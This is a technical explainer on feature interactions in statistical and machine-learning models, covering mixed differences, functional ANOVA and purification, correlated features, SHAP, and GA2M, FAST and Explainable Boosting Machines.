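# Feature interactions in interpretable models and in deep networks

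## What a feature interaction is

Two features, or input variables, of a model interact when the effect of one on the prediction depends on the value of the other. Consider a model that predicts the price of a house from its latitude, longitude, age and local income. If ten more years of age lower every house's predicted price by the same amount, age does not interact with the other features. If moving north raises predicted prices near the coast but lowers them inland, the effect of latitude depends on longitude, so those two features interact. Words can also be features. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, give "not good" as a simple example, since "not" reverses what "good" would otherwise contribute.

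Interest in interactions dates back to the nineteenth century, when John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert ran factorial experiments, which test every combination of several conditions, at the Rothamsted agricultural station. In the 1920s, the statistician Ronald Fisher argued that only such designs give information about interactions. Sometimes the interaction is itself the finding. *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees* (Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues, 2008) reports a strong interaction between time and location in bird counts, because an eye disease was spreading slowly out of the northeastern United States and so the yearly counts changed differently from place to place.

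Some models give each interaction a separate term, which a user can plot or read as a number. Deep neural networks, which pass their inputs through layers of simple computing units, can learn the same interactions without separate terms for them. What counts as an interaction partly determines how much a list of explicit terms can recover of what a network learns.

### Main effects, interactions and order

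The simplest model with an interaction is f = w1x1 + w2x2 + w3x1x2, where x1 and x2 are features and the w's are fixed numbers. The terms w1x1 and w2x2 are main effects, because each depends on one feature alone. The product w3x1x2 is an interaction. An interaction's order is the number of features in it. An interaction of two features is pairwise, and one of three or more is higher-order.

An interaction need not be a product, so the general definition works by exclusion. In the version that Sorokina and colleagues use, a function f shows no interaction between xi and xj if one can write

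f(x) = g(x without xi) + h(x without xj).

Two features xi and xj interact in a function f when f cannot be written as a sum g + h, where g leaves out xi and h leaves out xj. Apart from that restriction, g and h can use the features in any way. Similarly, a set of K features interacts jointly when f cannot be written as a sum of K functions that each leave out at least one member of the set. For example, sin(x1 + x2) contains an interaction, even though the features are only added inside the sine, because it cannot be written as a function of x1 plus a function of x2.

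A formula can also appear to have more interactions than it does. Lou, Caruana and colleagues, in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, give the example f = log(x1²x3) + x2x3, where x1 and x3 are positive. A logarithm turns products into sums, so f = 2log(x1) + log(x3) + x2x3. The variables x1 and x2 don't interact, because f is the sum of 2log(x1) + log(x3), which leaves out x2, and x2x3, which leaves out x1. Similarly, x1 and x3 don't interact, because f is the sum of 2log(x1), which leaves out x3, and log(x3) + x2x3, which leaves out x1. The only interaction is between x2 and x3, because the term x2x3 contains both variables and, as the next calculation will show, no rewriting of f can separate them.

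Correlation describes how features occur together in the data, whereas an interaction describes how a function combines them, and either can be present without the other. A term that names two features does not always express an interaction. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) describes a classifier with named pair terms in four forms: the product of two features, their absolute difference, their plain difference and their sum. The product and the absolute difference are interactions. The plain difference and the sum are composite features, which may be convenient for a reader but can each be separated into two main effects.

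The score that classifier uses to pick its pairs also measures something else, namely the information that two features jointly carry about the outcome minus the information each carries alone. For example, let x1 and x2 be independent coin flips, each worth 0 or 1, and let the outcome be their sum. The pair carries 1.5 bits of information about the outcome and each coin carries 0.5 bits, so the score is 0.5 bits even though the outcome is additive.

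### The mixed difference

Nobody can try out every possible g and h. The mixed difference replaces that search with arithmetic. Choose a start and an end value for two features, hold all the others fixed, and subtract from the effect of changing both the effects of changing each alone. With 0 as the start and 1 as the end, this comes to

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0).

The function f = 3x1 + 2x2 + 4x1x2 equals 0 at (0,0), 3 at (1,0), 2 at (0,1) and 9 at (1,1), so its mixed difference is 9 − 2 − 3 + 0 = 4. The main effects cancel, leaving the coefficient of the product. The split into main effects and interaction is partly a convention, since measuring x2 from 1 instead of 0 changes the coefficient of x1 from 3 to 7, but the mixed difference stays at 4. The mixed difference does depend on the length of the step. From (0,0) to (2,2), it is 26 − 4 − 6 + 0 = 16.

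If f is the sum of g, which doesn't depend on x1, and h, which doesn't depend on x2, the mixed difference must be zero. The function g has the same value at (1,1) as at (0,1), and those values have opposite signs in the mixed difference, so they cancel. Its values at (1,0) and (0,0) cancel too, and h cancels by the same reasoning. A single nonzero mixed difference therefore proves an interaction. In the logarithm example, when x2 moves from 0 to 1 and x3 from 1 to 2, the logarithms cancel and the x2x3 term leaves 2 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 1, so x2 and x3 interact.

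A mixed difference of zero at one choice of values proves much less, because the function may behave differently elsewhere. But if the mixed difference is zero for every choice of values, then f(x1, x2) = f(x1, 0) + f(0, x2) − f(0, 0) everywhere, which is the split in the definition. For smooth functions, one can instead use a derivative with respect to both features. Tsang and colleagues note in their survey that this derivative test does not apply to many common networks, whose output consists of flat pieces joined at creases. The mixed difference still works for these networks.

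### Higher orders contain lower ones

A joint interaction of k features requires an interaction among every k − 1 of them, and so on down to the pairs. To see why for three features, suppose that x1, x2 and x3 interact jointly but x1 and x2 do not interact as a pair. Then f is the sum of a function that omits x1 and a function that omits x2. Adding a zero function, which omits x3, splits f into three functions that each omit one of the features, which contradicts the assumption that the three interact jointly. The same argument works for larger k. In the product x1x2x3, for example, the mixed difference of x1 and x2 from 0 to 1 is 1 when x3 = 1 and 0 when x3 = 0, so the pair interacts by an amount that depends on x3.

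If three features have a three-way interaction, every pair of them also interacts, so a search only needs to test triples whose pairs all interact. But all three pairs can interact without a three-way interaction. Sorokina and colleagues give the example x1x2 + x2x3 + x1x3, which has no three-way interaction because each term leaves out one feature. The list of interacting pairs is therefore the same for this function as for x1x2x3, which does have a three-way interaction.

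### The scale of the output

Whether two features interact depends on how one measures the output. The area of a rectangle is length times width. When both go from 1 to 2, the mixed difference of the area is 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1, so length and width interact. The mixed difference of the logarithm of the area is log 4 − log 2 − log 2 + log 1 = 0, because the logarithm turns any product of positive features into a sum.

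A change of scale can also create an interaction. Many classifiers add up contributions in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens over the chance that it does not, and then convert the total into a probability. Suppose a patient starts at log-odds of −4 and each of two risk factors adds 2. The factors do not interact in log-odds, but the probability is 1.8% with neither factor, 11.9% with either one and 50% with both, a mixed difference of about 28 percentage points. Two analysts can therefore disagree about whether a model contains an interaction because one looked at log-odds and the other at probabilities. To handle this, additive models, whose output is a sum of functions of single features, use a link function, which converts the expected outcome to the scale on which the contributions add.

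Some interactions remain under any change of scale. Krishnamoorthy imagines a patient whose risk depends on the combination of two biomarkers, neither of which predicts anything alone. This can happen if risk is high (1) when exactly one biomarker is raised and low (0) otherwise. The mixed difference is then 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. If any two different numbers replace 0 and 1, the size of the mixed difference is twice the gap between them, so it is never zero.

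### How a network couples its inputs

A multilayer network, or multilayer perceptron, computes its output in stages. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies every feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function called the activation. A common activation, ReLU, keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero. Each later hidden layer does the same with the outputs of the layer before it, and the prediction is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. In symbols, layer l computes h(l) = φ(W(l)h(l−1) + b(l)), where h(0) is the list of features, W(l) holds the weights, b(l) holds the biases, and φ is the activation. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the predictions fit the data.

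The activation makes interactions possible, because without it the whole network would reduce to one weighted sum of the features. A single unit is enough to produce an interaction. For example, max(x1 + x2 − 1, 0) outputs 0 at (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), and 1 at (1,1), so its mixed difference is 1, the same as for the product x1x2. Its only parameters are a weight of 1 for each feature and a bias of −1, so no parameter is specific to the pair. The interaction comes from the bend in the activation, because the value of x2 determines whether a change in x1 raises x1 + x2 − 1 above zero.

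The strength of such a coupling depends mostly on the smaller weight. In *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2018) fitted the best quadratic function to a unit max(a1x1 + a2x2, 0), with both features between −1 and 1, and derived a formula for the coefficient on x1x2. The formula gives 0.6 when both weights are 1, and about 0.075 when one of them is reduced to 0.1.

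The same paper proves that interacting features must meet at some hidden unit, either directly or through earlier units. The output is a weighted sum of the last layer's units. If each of those units lacked at least one of the interacting features, grouping the units by a feature they lack would split the output in the way that the definition of an interaction forbids. However, features that meet do not always interact. If u = w1x1 + w2x2, then max(u, 0) − max(−u, 0) = u, so two units that each couple x1 with x2 can cancel to leave an additive function. Exact cancellation is unlikely in a trained network. A bigger obstacle to identifying interactions from the connections alone is that trained weights are generally not zero, so every feature meets every other and every interaction appears possible.

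### The claim in three parts

This arrangement leads to a common complaint about deep networks. In their survey, Tsang and colleagues attribute the unintelligibility of deep networks to the ease with which they discover interactions. Li, Jaekel and Dellen (2026) write in *Modeling Nonlinear Feature Interactions with Product-Unit Residual Networks* that standard networks often capture interactions "only implicitly", in an entangled form that is hard to separate without explicit structure. They propose networks that multiply features explicitly. The usual contrast to deep networks is the GA2M of Lou and colleagues, an additive model with a small number of pairwise terms, each of which a user can view as a heat map.

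The complaint joins three statements that one can test separately:

1. The network has learned the interaction.
2. Nobody can read the interaction from the network.
3. An explicit term would capture the same thing.

A network can predict well without having learned an interaction. In 2018 experiments, Tsang and colleagues used a synthetic function that contained the square root of x8² + x9² + x10², a joint interaction of three features. A network with an extra branch for each single feature approximated this term with separate parabolas, one per feature, so there was little of that interaction in the network to find.

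Anyone with access to a network can inspect every weight and compute the output for any input. Whether its interactions "cannot be read" therefore depends on the method, and the claim can be true of looking at the weights but false of a calculation. For example, in *Learning nonlinear interactions and cross-feature couplings with product-unit residual networks*, a sequel to the product-unit paper, Li, Jaekel and Dellen (2026) trained ordinary multilayer perceptrons on noisy data from x1x2 + x3x4, with 20 irrelevant features added. They ranked all 276 pairs of features by the average size of their mixed differences, and the two true pairs ranked highest in all 15 repetitions.

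Whether an explicit term can capture the same interaction depends on the term's form. The product x1x2 agrees with the unit max(x1 + x2 − 1, 0) when each input is 0 or 1, but at (0.5, 0.5) the product is 0.25 and the unit gives 0. A heat map that can take any shape would match the unit everywhere. No heat map of two features can represent x1x2x3, however, and Krishnamoorthy reports that his classifier, which includes only pairwise interactions, does worse on data that require higher-order interactions.

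### Two targets of recovery

The claim that a method recovers interactions can refer to interactions in the generating function or in the fitted network. The generating function is the rule that produced the data, and researchers know it only when they have made the data themselves. The interactions in the fitted network are those it has learned, whether or not they match the generating function.

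Both targets are useful. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) showed this for scores of single features, which involve the same choice as scores of interactions. An applicant refused a loan needs to know about the bank's model, because that model made the decision. In a test on lending data, scores that credit only the features a model uses were the better guide to lowering its predicted risk of default. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares little about any particular model. When the response was simulated from 40 of 1,000 genes, scores that share credit among correlated genes found more of those 40.

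A network can fail to learn an interaction that is in the generating function. Li and colleagues also trained networks on x1x2x3 + x4x5x6x7, which contains nine interacting pairs. In the ordinary networks, the top nine pairs by mixed difference included only a third of them. The prediction error suggests that the problem was in the networks rather than the measurement. A model that fitted the three-way product perfectly and ignored the four-way product would have a typical error of about 0.11, and the ordinary networks' error was higher, at 0.135. They had probably not learned the four-way product, so a method that left it out would have described them correctly.

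A network can also contain interactions that the generating function lacks. On a standard synthetic benchmark with a single true pair, the ordinary networks in the same paper ranked that pair first every time, but it accounted for only 31% of their total interaction strength. The rest came from pairs that don't interact in the generating function. Reporting only the true pair would therefore fully describe the interactions in the data but omit most of the interaction strength in the network.

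Even a highly accurate model can have different interactions from the function that generated the data. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exploring the Cloud of Feature Interaction Scores in a Rashomon Set* that equally accurate models can differ in their interactions. For example, if x1 and x3 always rise and fall together in the data, a network that multiplies x1 by x2 predicts as well as one that multiplies x3 by x2, but only one of them matches the generating function. On real data, where that function is unknown, a researcher can still check a reported interaction against the network by changing the inputs and recomputing the output. Checking it against the world requires new data in which x1 and x3 vary separately.

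## Separating an interaction from the main effects

A model with explicit pairwise terms seems easy to read, with a curve for each feature's main effect and a heat map for each interaction. But the same predictions can come with different curves and heat maps. *SCAN* (2026), which describes a neural network with a separate component for each selected set of features, gives the example

x1 + x2 + x1x2 = −x1 + x2 + x1(x2 + 2).

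The two sides are equal for every input, but the main effect of x1 slopes upwards on the left and downwards on the right. The same function also equals (x1 + 1)(x2 + 1) − 1, which has no main effects.

Adding any function of x1 alone to a pair term and subtracting it from the main effect of x1 changes no predictions. The mixed difference of the pair term also stays the same, but the pair term's heat map may then show main effects as well as the interaction.

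*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with two yes-or-no features. A heat map of AND (1 only if both features are 1) looks different from one of OR (1 if either is). But x1 OR x2 equals x1 + x2 − (x1 AND x2), so a model can replace one heat map with the other if it also adjusts the main effects. Removing the main effects leaves the same checkerboard in both cases, with opposite signs.

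### The functional ANOVA decomposition

The usual remedy is the functional ANOVA decomposition, named after the analysis of variance in statistics. It writes a function as

f(x) = f0 + Σ fi(xi) + Σ fij(xi, xj) + …,

with one term for every set of features. Every term except the constant f0 must average to zero over each of its features while the others stay fixed. These averages require a distribution of inputs. Wassily Hoeffding's original version, from 1948, assumes that the features are independent.

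The zero-mean conditions prevent effects from being moved between terms. Moving a function a(x1) from the main effect of x1 into the pair term changes the pair term's average over x2 from zero to a(x1), which breaks the condition unless a(x1) is zero everywhere.

When the features are independent, each term can be computed from average predictions. The constant f0 is the overall average prediction. The main effect f1(x1) is the average prediction at that value of x1, minus f0. The pair term f12(x1, x2) is the average prediction at those two values, minus f0, f1(x1) and f2(x2). The terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of f, and we can calculate the share that comes from interactions.

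For a two-way table of predictions, the calculation is short: from every cell, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add back the overall mean. Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, who use the size of the remaining table to rank pairs, give the predictions in this example:

| | Prediction, x2 = 0 | Prediction, x2 = 1 | Row mean | Interaction, x2 = 0 | Interaction, x2 = 1 |
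|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1 | 100 | 120 | 110 | 6.7 | −6.7 |
| x1 = 2 | 90 | 110 | 100 | 6.7 | −6.7 |
| x1 = 3 | 70 | 130 | 100 | −13.3 | 13.3 |
| Column mean | 86.7 | 120 | 103.3 | 0 | 0 |

If the 130 were 90, raising x2 would add 20 in every row and every interaction value would be zero. The extra 40 in that one cell changes all six interaction values, because it also raises the means of its row, its column and the whole table. A strong colour in a purified heat map therefore does not always mean that the model treats that combination specially.

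### How much of a product is interaction

A formula can suggest a stronger interaction than the decomposition finds. Take f = x1x2, with both features independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The average prediction is 1/4, and the average at a given x1 is x1/2. The decomposition is therefore

x1x2 = 1/4 + (x1 − 0.5)/2 + (x2 − 0.5)/2 + (x1 − 0.5)(x2 − 0.5).

Suppose a model predicts the product x1x2 of two independent features, each uniform from 0 to 1. Each feature has variance 1/12, so each main effect has variance 1/48 and the interaction has variance 1/144. The interaction accounts for 1/7 of the total variance of 7/144. If the features are instead uniform from −1 to 1, the average prediction is zero at any value of either feature, so both main effects are zero and the interaction accounts for all of the variance.

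For independent features that both have mean m and variance s², the interaction's share is s²/(s² + 2m²). When both features lie between 10 and 11, the share falls to about 0.04%. Raising x1 by 1 then adds between 10 and 11 to the prediction, depending on x2, so the effect of x1 is nearly constant. The mixed difference for a given step is the same in all three ranges because it measures how the function combines two features, while the share of variance measures how much the interaction matters across a particular set of inputs.

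### Purification

Lengerich and colleagues provide an algorithm, which they call purification, for imposing the zero-mean conditions on a model after training. It applies to models whose terms are constant within bins, such as those built from decision trees. For a model with pairwise terms, it works as follows:

1. Write each pair term as a table with one cell for each combination of bins, and weight the cells by how common the combinations are.
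2. Subtract the weighted mean of each row from that row, and add it to the main effect of the row's feature.
3. Do the same for the columns.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every row and column has mean zero.
5. Move the mean of each main effect into the constant.

For higher-order terms, the algorithm starts with the terms that involve the most features and moves their means into lower-order terms. Each step adds to one term exactly what it takes from another, so the predictions never change.

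With equal weights, one pass over the rows and columns is enough. For other weights, the paper states that the amount left to move at least halves with each iteration, but this cannot be true for strongly correlated features. If two yes-or-no features are each evenly split and agree 99% of the time, a full pass over the rows and columns can leave 96% of that amount unmoved. In the paper's own simulations with random weights, the first iteration moved almost everything.

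Purification changed the interpretation of several fitted models. In a model of Californian house prices, the original heat map for latitude and longitude showed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Los Angeles and San Francisco caused this by affecting the separate latitude and longitude terms, and purification removed it. Lengerich and colleagues also trained models to imitate COMPAS, a risk score that informs bail decisions in the United States. Many main effects read directly from boosted trees had the opposite sign to those in other additive models, but agreement was much better after purification.

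GA2Ms need less correction because Lou and colleagues' procedure fits the main effects first and then searches the residuals for pairs. In a model of deaths in intensive care, purification hardly changed the GA2M's curve for age but clearly changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory measurement involved in many interactions. Some purified curves were also more jagged than the originals, so the pair terms had been hiding noise.

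Functions used to generate simulated data also need purifying. An earlier genetics simulation had suggested that random forests, which average many decision trees, learn interactions poorly. Two of its functions were x1x2 and x1 + x2 + x1x2, where each feature is 0 or 1. When purified under uniform weights, both contain the same interaction, but the second has main effects three times as strong. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that the forests found interactions more readily when the features involved also had strong main effects.

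### Correlated features

When features are correlated, averaging can create an interaction that the function does not contain. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, demonstrate this with an additive function of two normally distributed features. Suppose f = x1 + x2, both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The average prediction at a given x1 is 1.5x1, because the average x2 there is half of x1. The average at a given x2 is 1.5x2 for the same reason. Subtracting both from f leaves a pair term of −0.5x1 − 0.5x2, although the features do not interact.

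One alternative is to average over each feature separately, as if the features were independent. *SCAN* and *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA model* (2025) both do this, using the observed values of each feature. The function x1 + x2 then keeps its correct main effects. However, the averages include predictions that no data supports, because they combine feature values that never occur together. For example, the latitude of one Californian town and the longitude of another may give a point in the ocean.

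Giles Hooker's generalised functional ANOVA (2007) keeps the real joint distribution and relaxes the conditions instead. Each term must be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller set of its own features. A pair term must therefore average to zero at each value of x1 and at each value of x2, but the two main effects may be correlated. In Owen and Prieur's example, x1 + x2 with no pair term meets these conditions. Purification produces this decomposition if its weights are the joint frequencies of the features.

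Correlation can then move most of a product into the main effects. Let f = x1x2, where the features are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. Hooker's conditions give each feature the main effect c(x² − 1), with c = ρ/(1 + ρ²), and the interaction's share of the variance is

((1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²))².

This is 100% when ρ = 0, 36% when ρ = 0.5 and about 1% when ρ = 0.9. When the features are nearly identical, x1x2 is hard to tell apart from x1², which needs no interaction. *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?* (2026) points out that in such cases the data may not determine an interaction's order, so a model that must assign one does so arbitrarily and may assign a different one when retrained. Detection tests can also report a pair that doesn't interact, only because its features are correlated with those that do.

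Hooker's decomposition has several drawbacks. It depends on the joint distribution, which is hard to estimate for many features. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) explains that the terms can no longer be calculated one after another, because each depends on the others. Different terms can also be correlated, so their variances need not add up to the total variance, and Owen and Prieur note that a feature's importance can be negative. The usual conditions for a unique decomposition exclude data with holes, for example when x1 can never exceed x2. They also exclude correlated normal features, although the two functions above still decompose easily in that case.

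### Decomposing a trained network

*Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) makes Hooker's decomposition easier to compute for continuous features, provided that every region of a bounded box has some data. It builds each term from polynomials divided by the density of the features involved. The density cancels in the average, so the terms meet Hooker's conditions automatically. The remaining steps are to estimate the densities and fit the coefficients to a model's predictions, which requires no access to its weights.

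Ferrere and colleagues applied this to networks trained on six tabular datasets. Terms of at most two features reproduced between 88% and 99% of the variance in the networks' predictions. For three datasets they used only main effects, which reproduced 88% of the variance for Californian house prices. Latitude and longitude could still interact strongly in that network. They are highly correlated because California runs from northwest to southeast, so the main effects may have absorbed part of their joint effect.

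*NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) instead uses the network's last hidden layer. It feeds in one feature at a time, with the others at a baseline such as zero, and records which patterns of predictions the layer can produce. It then does the same for all the other features together. A projection assigns to the single feature only the part of the prediction that the others do not account for, which reduces double counting. The method produces one curve per feature and a single remainder for all interactions, so it separates interactions from main effects but not from each other.

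### The link to Shapley values

SHAP, a popular method for explaining models, uses Shapley values from game theory to divide a prediction among individual features. If the features are independent, a feature's SHAP value is its main effect plus an equal share of every interaction it belongs to: half of each pairwise term, a third of each three-way term, and so on. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* obtains the same formula for correlated features by changing the conditions that the main effects and interactions must satisfy. This result applies to the version of SHAP that ignores correlations when it fills in missing features.

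For the function x1x2 with inputs between 0 and 1, the constant, both main effects and the interaction each equal 0.25 at the point (1,1). Each feature's SHAP value is 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375. An additive model with main effects of 0.375 would give the same SHAP values, so a SHAP value alone cannot show whether the features interact.

Owen and Prieur recommend Shapley values for a different purpose, measuring how much of the variance each feature explains. These values are never negative, and they can be used even when some combinations of feature values don't occur. But a feature that the function doesn't use can still receive credit if it is correlated with one that the function does use. For example, if f = x1, and x2 has correlation ρ with x1, then x2 receives ρ²/2 of the variance.

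### Comparing a readable model with a network

A readable model and a network can make identical predictions and still appear to have different interactions. If both compute x1x2, an analyst who samples both inputs between 0 and 1 for one model and between −1 and 1 for the other will find interaction shares of 1/7 and 100%. Weighting all bins equally for one model and by the training data for the other is a subtler version of this mistake. Lengerich and colleagues recommend using the distribution of the data, but it must be estimated, and different estimates changed the strength of the main effects in the COMPAS models. A fair comparison therefore requires applying the same distribution to both models and purifying the readable one, because its original heat maps may contain main effects.

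The models' outputs must also be on the same scale. Lengerich and colleagues mix log(x1x2) with x1x2 in the function (1 − λ)log(x1x2) + λx1x2, with inputs between 0 and 1. The logarithm is additive, so the interaction is λ(x1 − 0.5)(x2 − 0.5), which is zero at λ = 0 and grows with λ without changing shape. Because changing the scale can create or remove an interaction, comparing a GA2M's log-odds terms with a network's probabilities would show differences even if the models were identical. Gao and Sun avoid this by decomposing outputs on the scale where contributions add. For a classification network, this usually means using the log-odds before the final step converts them to probabilities.

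## Additive models with selected interaction terms

A purified heat map shows a single interaction clearly, but even a modest dataset has a great many pairs to map. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs, and with 1,000 features there are 499,500. The GA2M, which Lou and colleagues introduced in 2013, gives a term only to selected pairs:

g(E[y]) = Σ fi(xi) + Σ fij(xi, xj).

Here E[y] is the expected outcome and g is the link function. Each fi is a curve for one feature, and each fij is a surface for one selected pair. The curves and surfaces can take any shape, so the main difficulty is choosing the pairs.

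### Fitting the main effects first

The most careful procedure would add one pair at a time. It would fit the model, compute the residuals (the outcomes minus the predictions), fit a trial term for every remaining pair, keep the best one and start again. This is too slow for large datasets, because every round fits thousands of trial terms and then refits the whole model. Lou and colleagues therefore use two stages:

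1. Fit the best model that has only main effects.
2. Freeze the main effects, rank all pairs by how well they could explain the residuals, and fit terms for the top K pairs to those residuals.

Both stages use gradient boosting, which builds a function by adding many small trees, each fitted to the remaining error. An ordinary tree chooses its cuts one at a time, which works badly in the second stage. Once the main effects are fitted, no cut on a single feature reduces the error much, so the first cut would be close to random. The procedure instead searches for three cuts together, one on xi and a separate cut on xj on each side of it. It then repeats the search with the two features swapped and keeps the better result.

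### How FAST ranks the pairs

The ranking method, called FAST, scores each pair with a very crude model of the residuals. One cut on each feature divides the data into four quadrants, and the crude model predicts the mean residual in each quadrant. FAST tries every combination of cuts and keeps the one with the smallest squared error. If quadrant r contains n_r examples whose residuals add up to S_r, the squared error falls by

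Σ S_r² / n_r,

summed over the four quadrants. The largest such drop measures the strength of the interaction.

FAST goes through the data only once, because doing so for every combination of cuts would be slow. It sorts each feature's values into bins and records the number of examples and the sum of the residuals in each cell of a two-way table. Running totals over the table then give both quantities for the quadrant where both features are low, at every combination of cuts (49 combinations with 8 bins per feature). Subtraction gives the totals for the other quadrants. For example, if the residuals for low xi add up to 30 and those for low xi and low xj add up to 12, the residuals for low xi and high xj add up to 18.

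Lou and colleagues tested FAST on 10,000 examples from a function with ten features and 11 interacting pairs. FAST ranked ten of the true pairs at the top but placed a false pair above the eleventh. The method of Sorokina and colleagues, which compares models that can and cannot include a given interaction, ranked all 11 true pairs first but took almost a week. FAST took about ten seconds, most of it spent fitting the main effects.

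FAST needs much more data when there are many features. With 100 features and 1,000 higher-order interactions, it needed about a million examples to reach an average precision above 0.7, where 1 means every interacting pair ranks above every non-interacting one.

Because FAST scores each pair separately, it can also propose a false pair, whose features are merely correlated with those that interact. In one test, x1 interacted with x2, and the function did not use x6. When x6 had a correlation of 0.95 with x1, FAST proposed the pair of x2 and x6. The weight of that term shrank quickly once the model fitted all the selected pairs together, so a false pair in the ranking need not become a strong term in the final model.

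### What a single cut misses

Suppose the residuals form a 2×2 XOR pattern, with +1 in two opposite quadrants and −1 in the other two. One cut on each feature separates the four quadrants, so FAST's crude model explains all of the variance. Neither feature has a main effect here, so FAST does not need main effects to find an interaction.

Now suppose the residuals form a 4×4 checkerboard of equally common squares, alternating between +1 and −1. Most squares within any quadrant cancel out. The best cuts isolate a corner square, which leaves quadrants of 1, 3, 3 and 9 squares, each with a total of +1 or −1. The drop in squared error is

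1 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/9 = 16/9,

out of a total of 16, or about 11%. FAST would therefore rank this pair below a 2×2 XOR pattern with only an eighth of its variance. For an n×n checkerboard, where n is even, the share is 1/(n − 1)², which is only 2% for an 8×8 board.

The problem lies in how FAST ranks pairs. A GA2M could fit the checkerboard if FAST selected the pair, because boosting adds up many small pieces, which can together form any table. FAST does better on smoother interactions. For the product x1x2, with both features uniform between −1 and 1, the best cuts explain 56% of the variance.

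### The 2013 results

Lou and colleagues compared GA2Ms with random forests on ten datasets, dividing each model's error by that of an additive model without interactions. The mean normalised error was 0.84 for GA2Ms and 0.83 for random forests on the five regression datasets, and 0.81 and 0.79 respectively on the five classification datasets. These results are now mainly of historical interest because recent comparisons, such as Krishnamoorthy's, use boosted trees as the accuracy benchmark.

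The averages show how useful pair terms were, but they say less about FAST. For the five datasets with the fewest features, the models included every pair, so the ranking made no difference. For the other five, they included 1,000 pairs, and the experiment also tried other ways of choosing them:

| Dataset | Pairs available (approx.) | Error with no pairs | Random pairs | Pairs with the strongest main effects | FAST |
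|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole | 1,100 | 21.62 | 11.37 | 10.81 | 10.59 |
| Spambase | 1,600 | 5.09% | 5.04% | 4.93% | 4.78% |
| Physics | 3,000 | 28.83% | 28.82% | 28.76% | 28.20% |
| MSLR10k | 9,200 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Gisette | 12.5 million | 3.95% | 3.53% | 3.08% | 2.91% |

On the Pole data, random pairs achieved most of the improvement. But the 1,000 pairs included most of those available, so a random choice would rarely miss an important one. Gisette and Physics are better tests of the ranking. On Physics, random pairs barely helped, while FAST reduced the error by about 0.6 percentage points. On Gisette, FAST reduced it by 1.0 point and random pairs by 0.4, although the results varied by about half a point between runs.

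The experiments showed that pair terms could nearly match a random forest. However, 1,000 heat maps are too many for a person to study, and the experiments did not show that a readable number of pair terms would perform as well.

### Explainable Boosting Machines

The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), part of the open-source library InterpretML, is a faster descendant of the GA2M. InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine* describes it as a tree-based additive model with automatic interaction detection. In lecture slides, Caruana (2020), a co-inventor of the GA2M, outlines the same two stages as in 2013, with FAST ranking the pairs and the user deciding how many to add.

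According to InterpretML's *Hyperparameters*, an EBM by default includes three pairs per feature for classification and five for regression. Since n features form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, the default covers every pair in a classification problem with up to seven features or a regression problem with up to 11. In those cases, FAST's blind spot doesn't affect which pairs enter the model. With 30 features, the classification default includes only 90 of the 435 pairs, so the selection depends on FAST's ranking.

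The same guide says regression models tend to predict best with 25 to 50 pairs per feature, but this is usually too many to interpret. It suggests starting with more pairs than wanted in the final model and then dropping the least important. Lou and colleagues measure a term's importance by the standard deviation of its contribution across the data, so a user can begin with the terms that change predictions most.

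### Neural versions and heredity

A neural additive model replaces each curve with a small neural network that takes one feature as input. Modeling pairs of features requires networks with two inputs, and the number of possible pairs grows quickly as features are added. Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions*, found that models with a network for every pair ran out of memory beyond about 100 features, even on a processor with 80 gigabytes. They instead use a fixed number of two-input networks and choose the pairs during training. Each input starts as a weighted mixture of all the features, and training gradually moves the weight onto one of them.

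Other methods narrow the search by assuming heredity, which limits interactions to pairs that include features already found to be important. Strong heredity requires both features in a pair to be important, while weak heredity requires at least one. If 10 of 100 features are important, strong heredity reduces the 4,950 possible pairs to 45, and weak heredity reduces them to 945. GAMI-Net, a neural GA2M, selects its pairs in three stages under a heredity constraint.

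Enouen and Liu, in *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection*, extend the idea to higher orders. They build their model as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network on all the features.
2. Measure the effect of each feature in that network with Archipelago, a method that works from a model's predictions, and keep the features whose effect exceeds a threshold.
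3. Consider a larger set of features only if more than half of its subsets with one feature fewer have passed. A pair needs both of its features to pass, and a triple needs at least two of its three pairs.
4. Measure the interaction strength of each remaining set, keep the strong ones, and repeat step 3 up to a chosen order.
5. Train a new model that has a small network for each set kept, and add up their outputs.

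Whether heredity is a safe assumption depends on how a feature's importance is defined. Enouen and Liu define a feature's strength as the average squared slope of the prediction with respect to that feature. For example, if f = x1x2, with both features independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the slope with respect to x1 is x2. This slope averages zero, but its square averages 1/3, so x1 counts as important even though it has no main effect. Under this definition, strong heredity always holds, because a feature that takes part in an interaction must affect the prediction somewhere.

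A method that selects features by their main effects would discard both x1 and x2 because their curves are flat. Enouen and Liu's search can avoid this error, but only if the ordinary network has learned the interaction.

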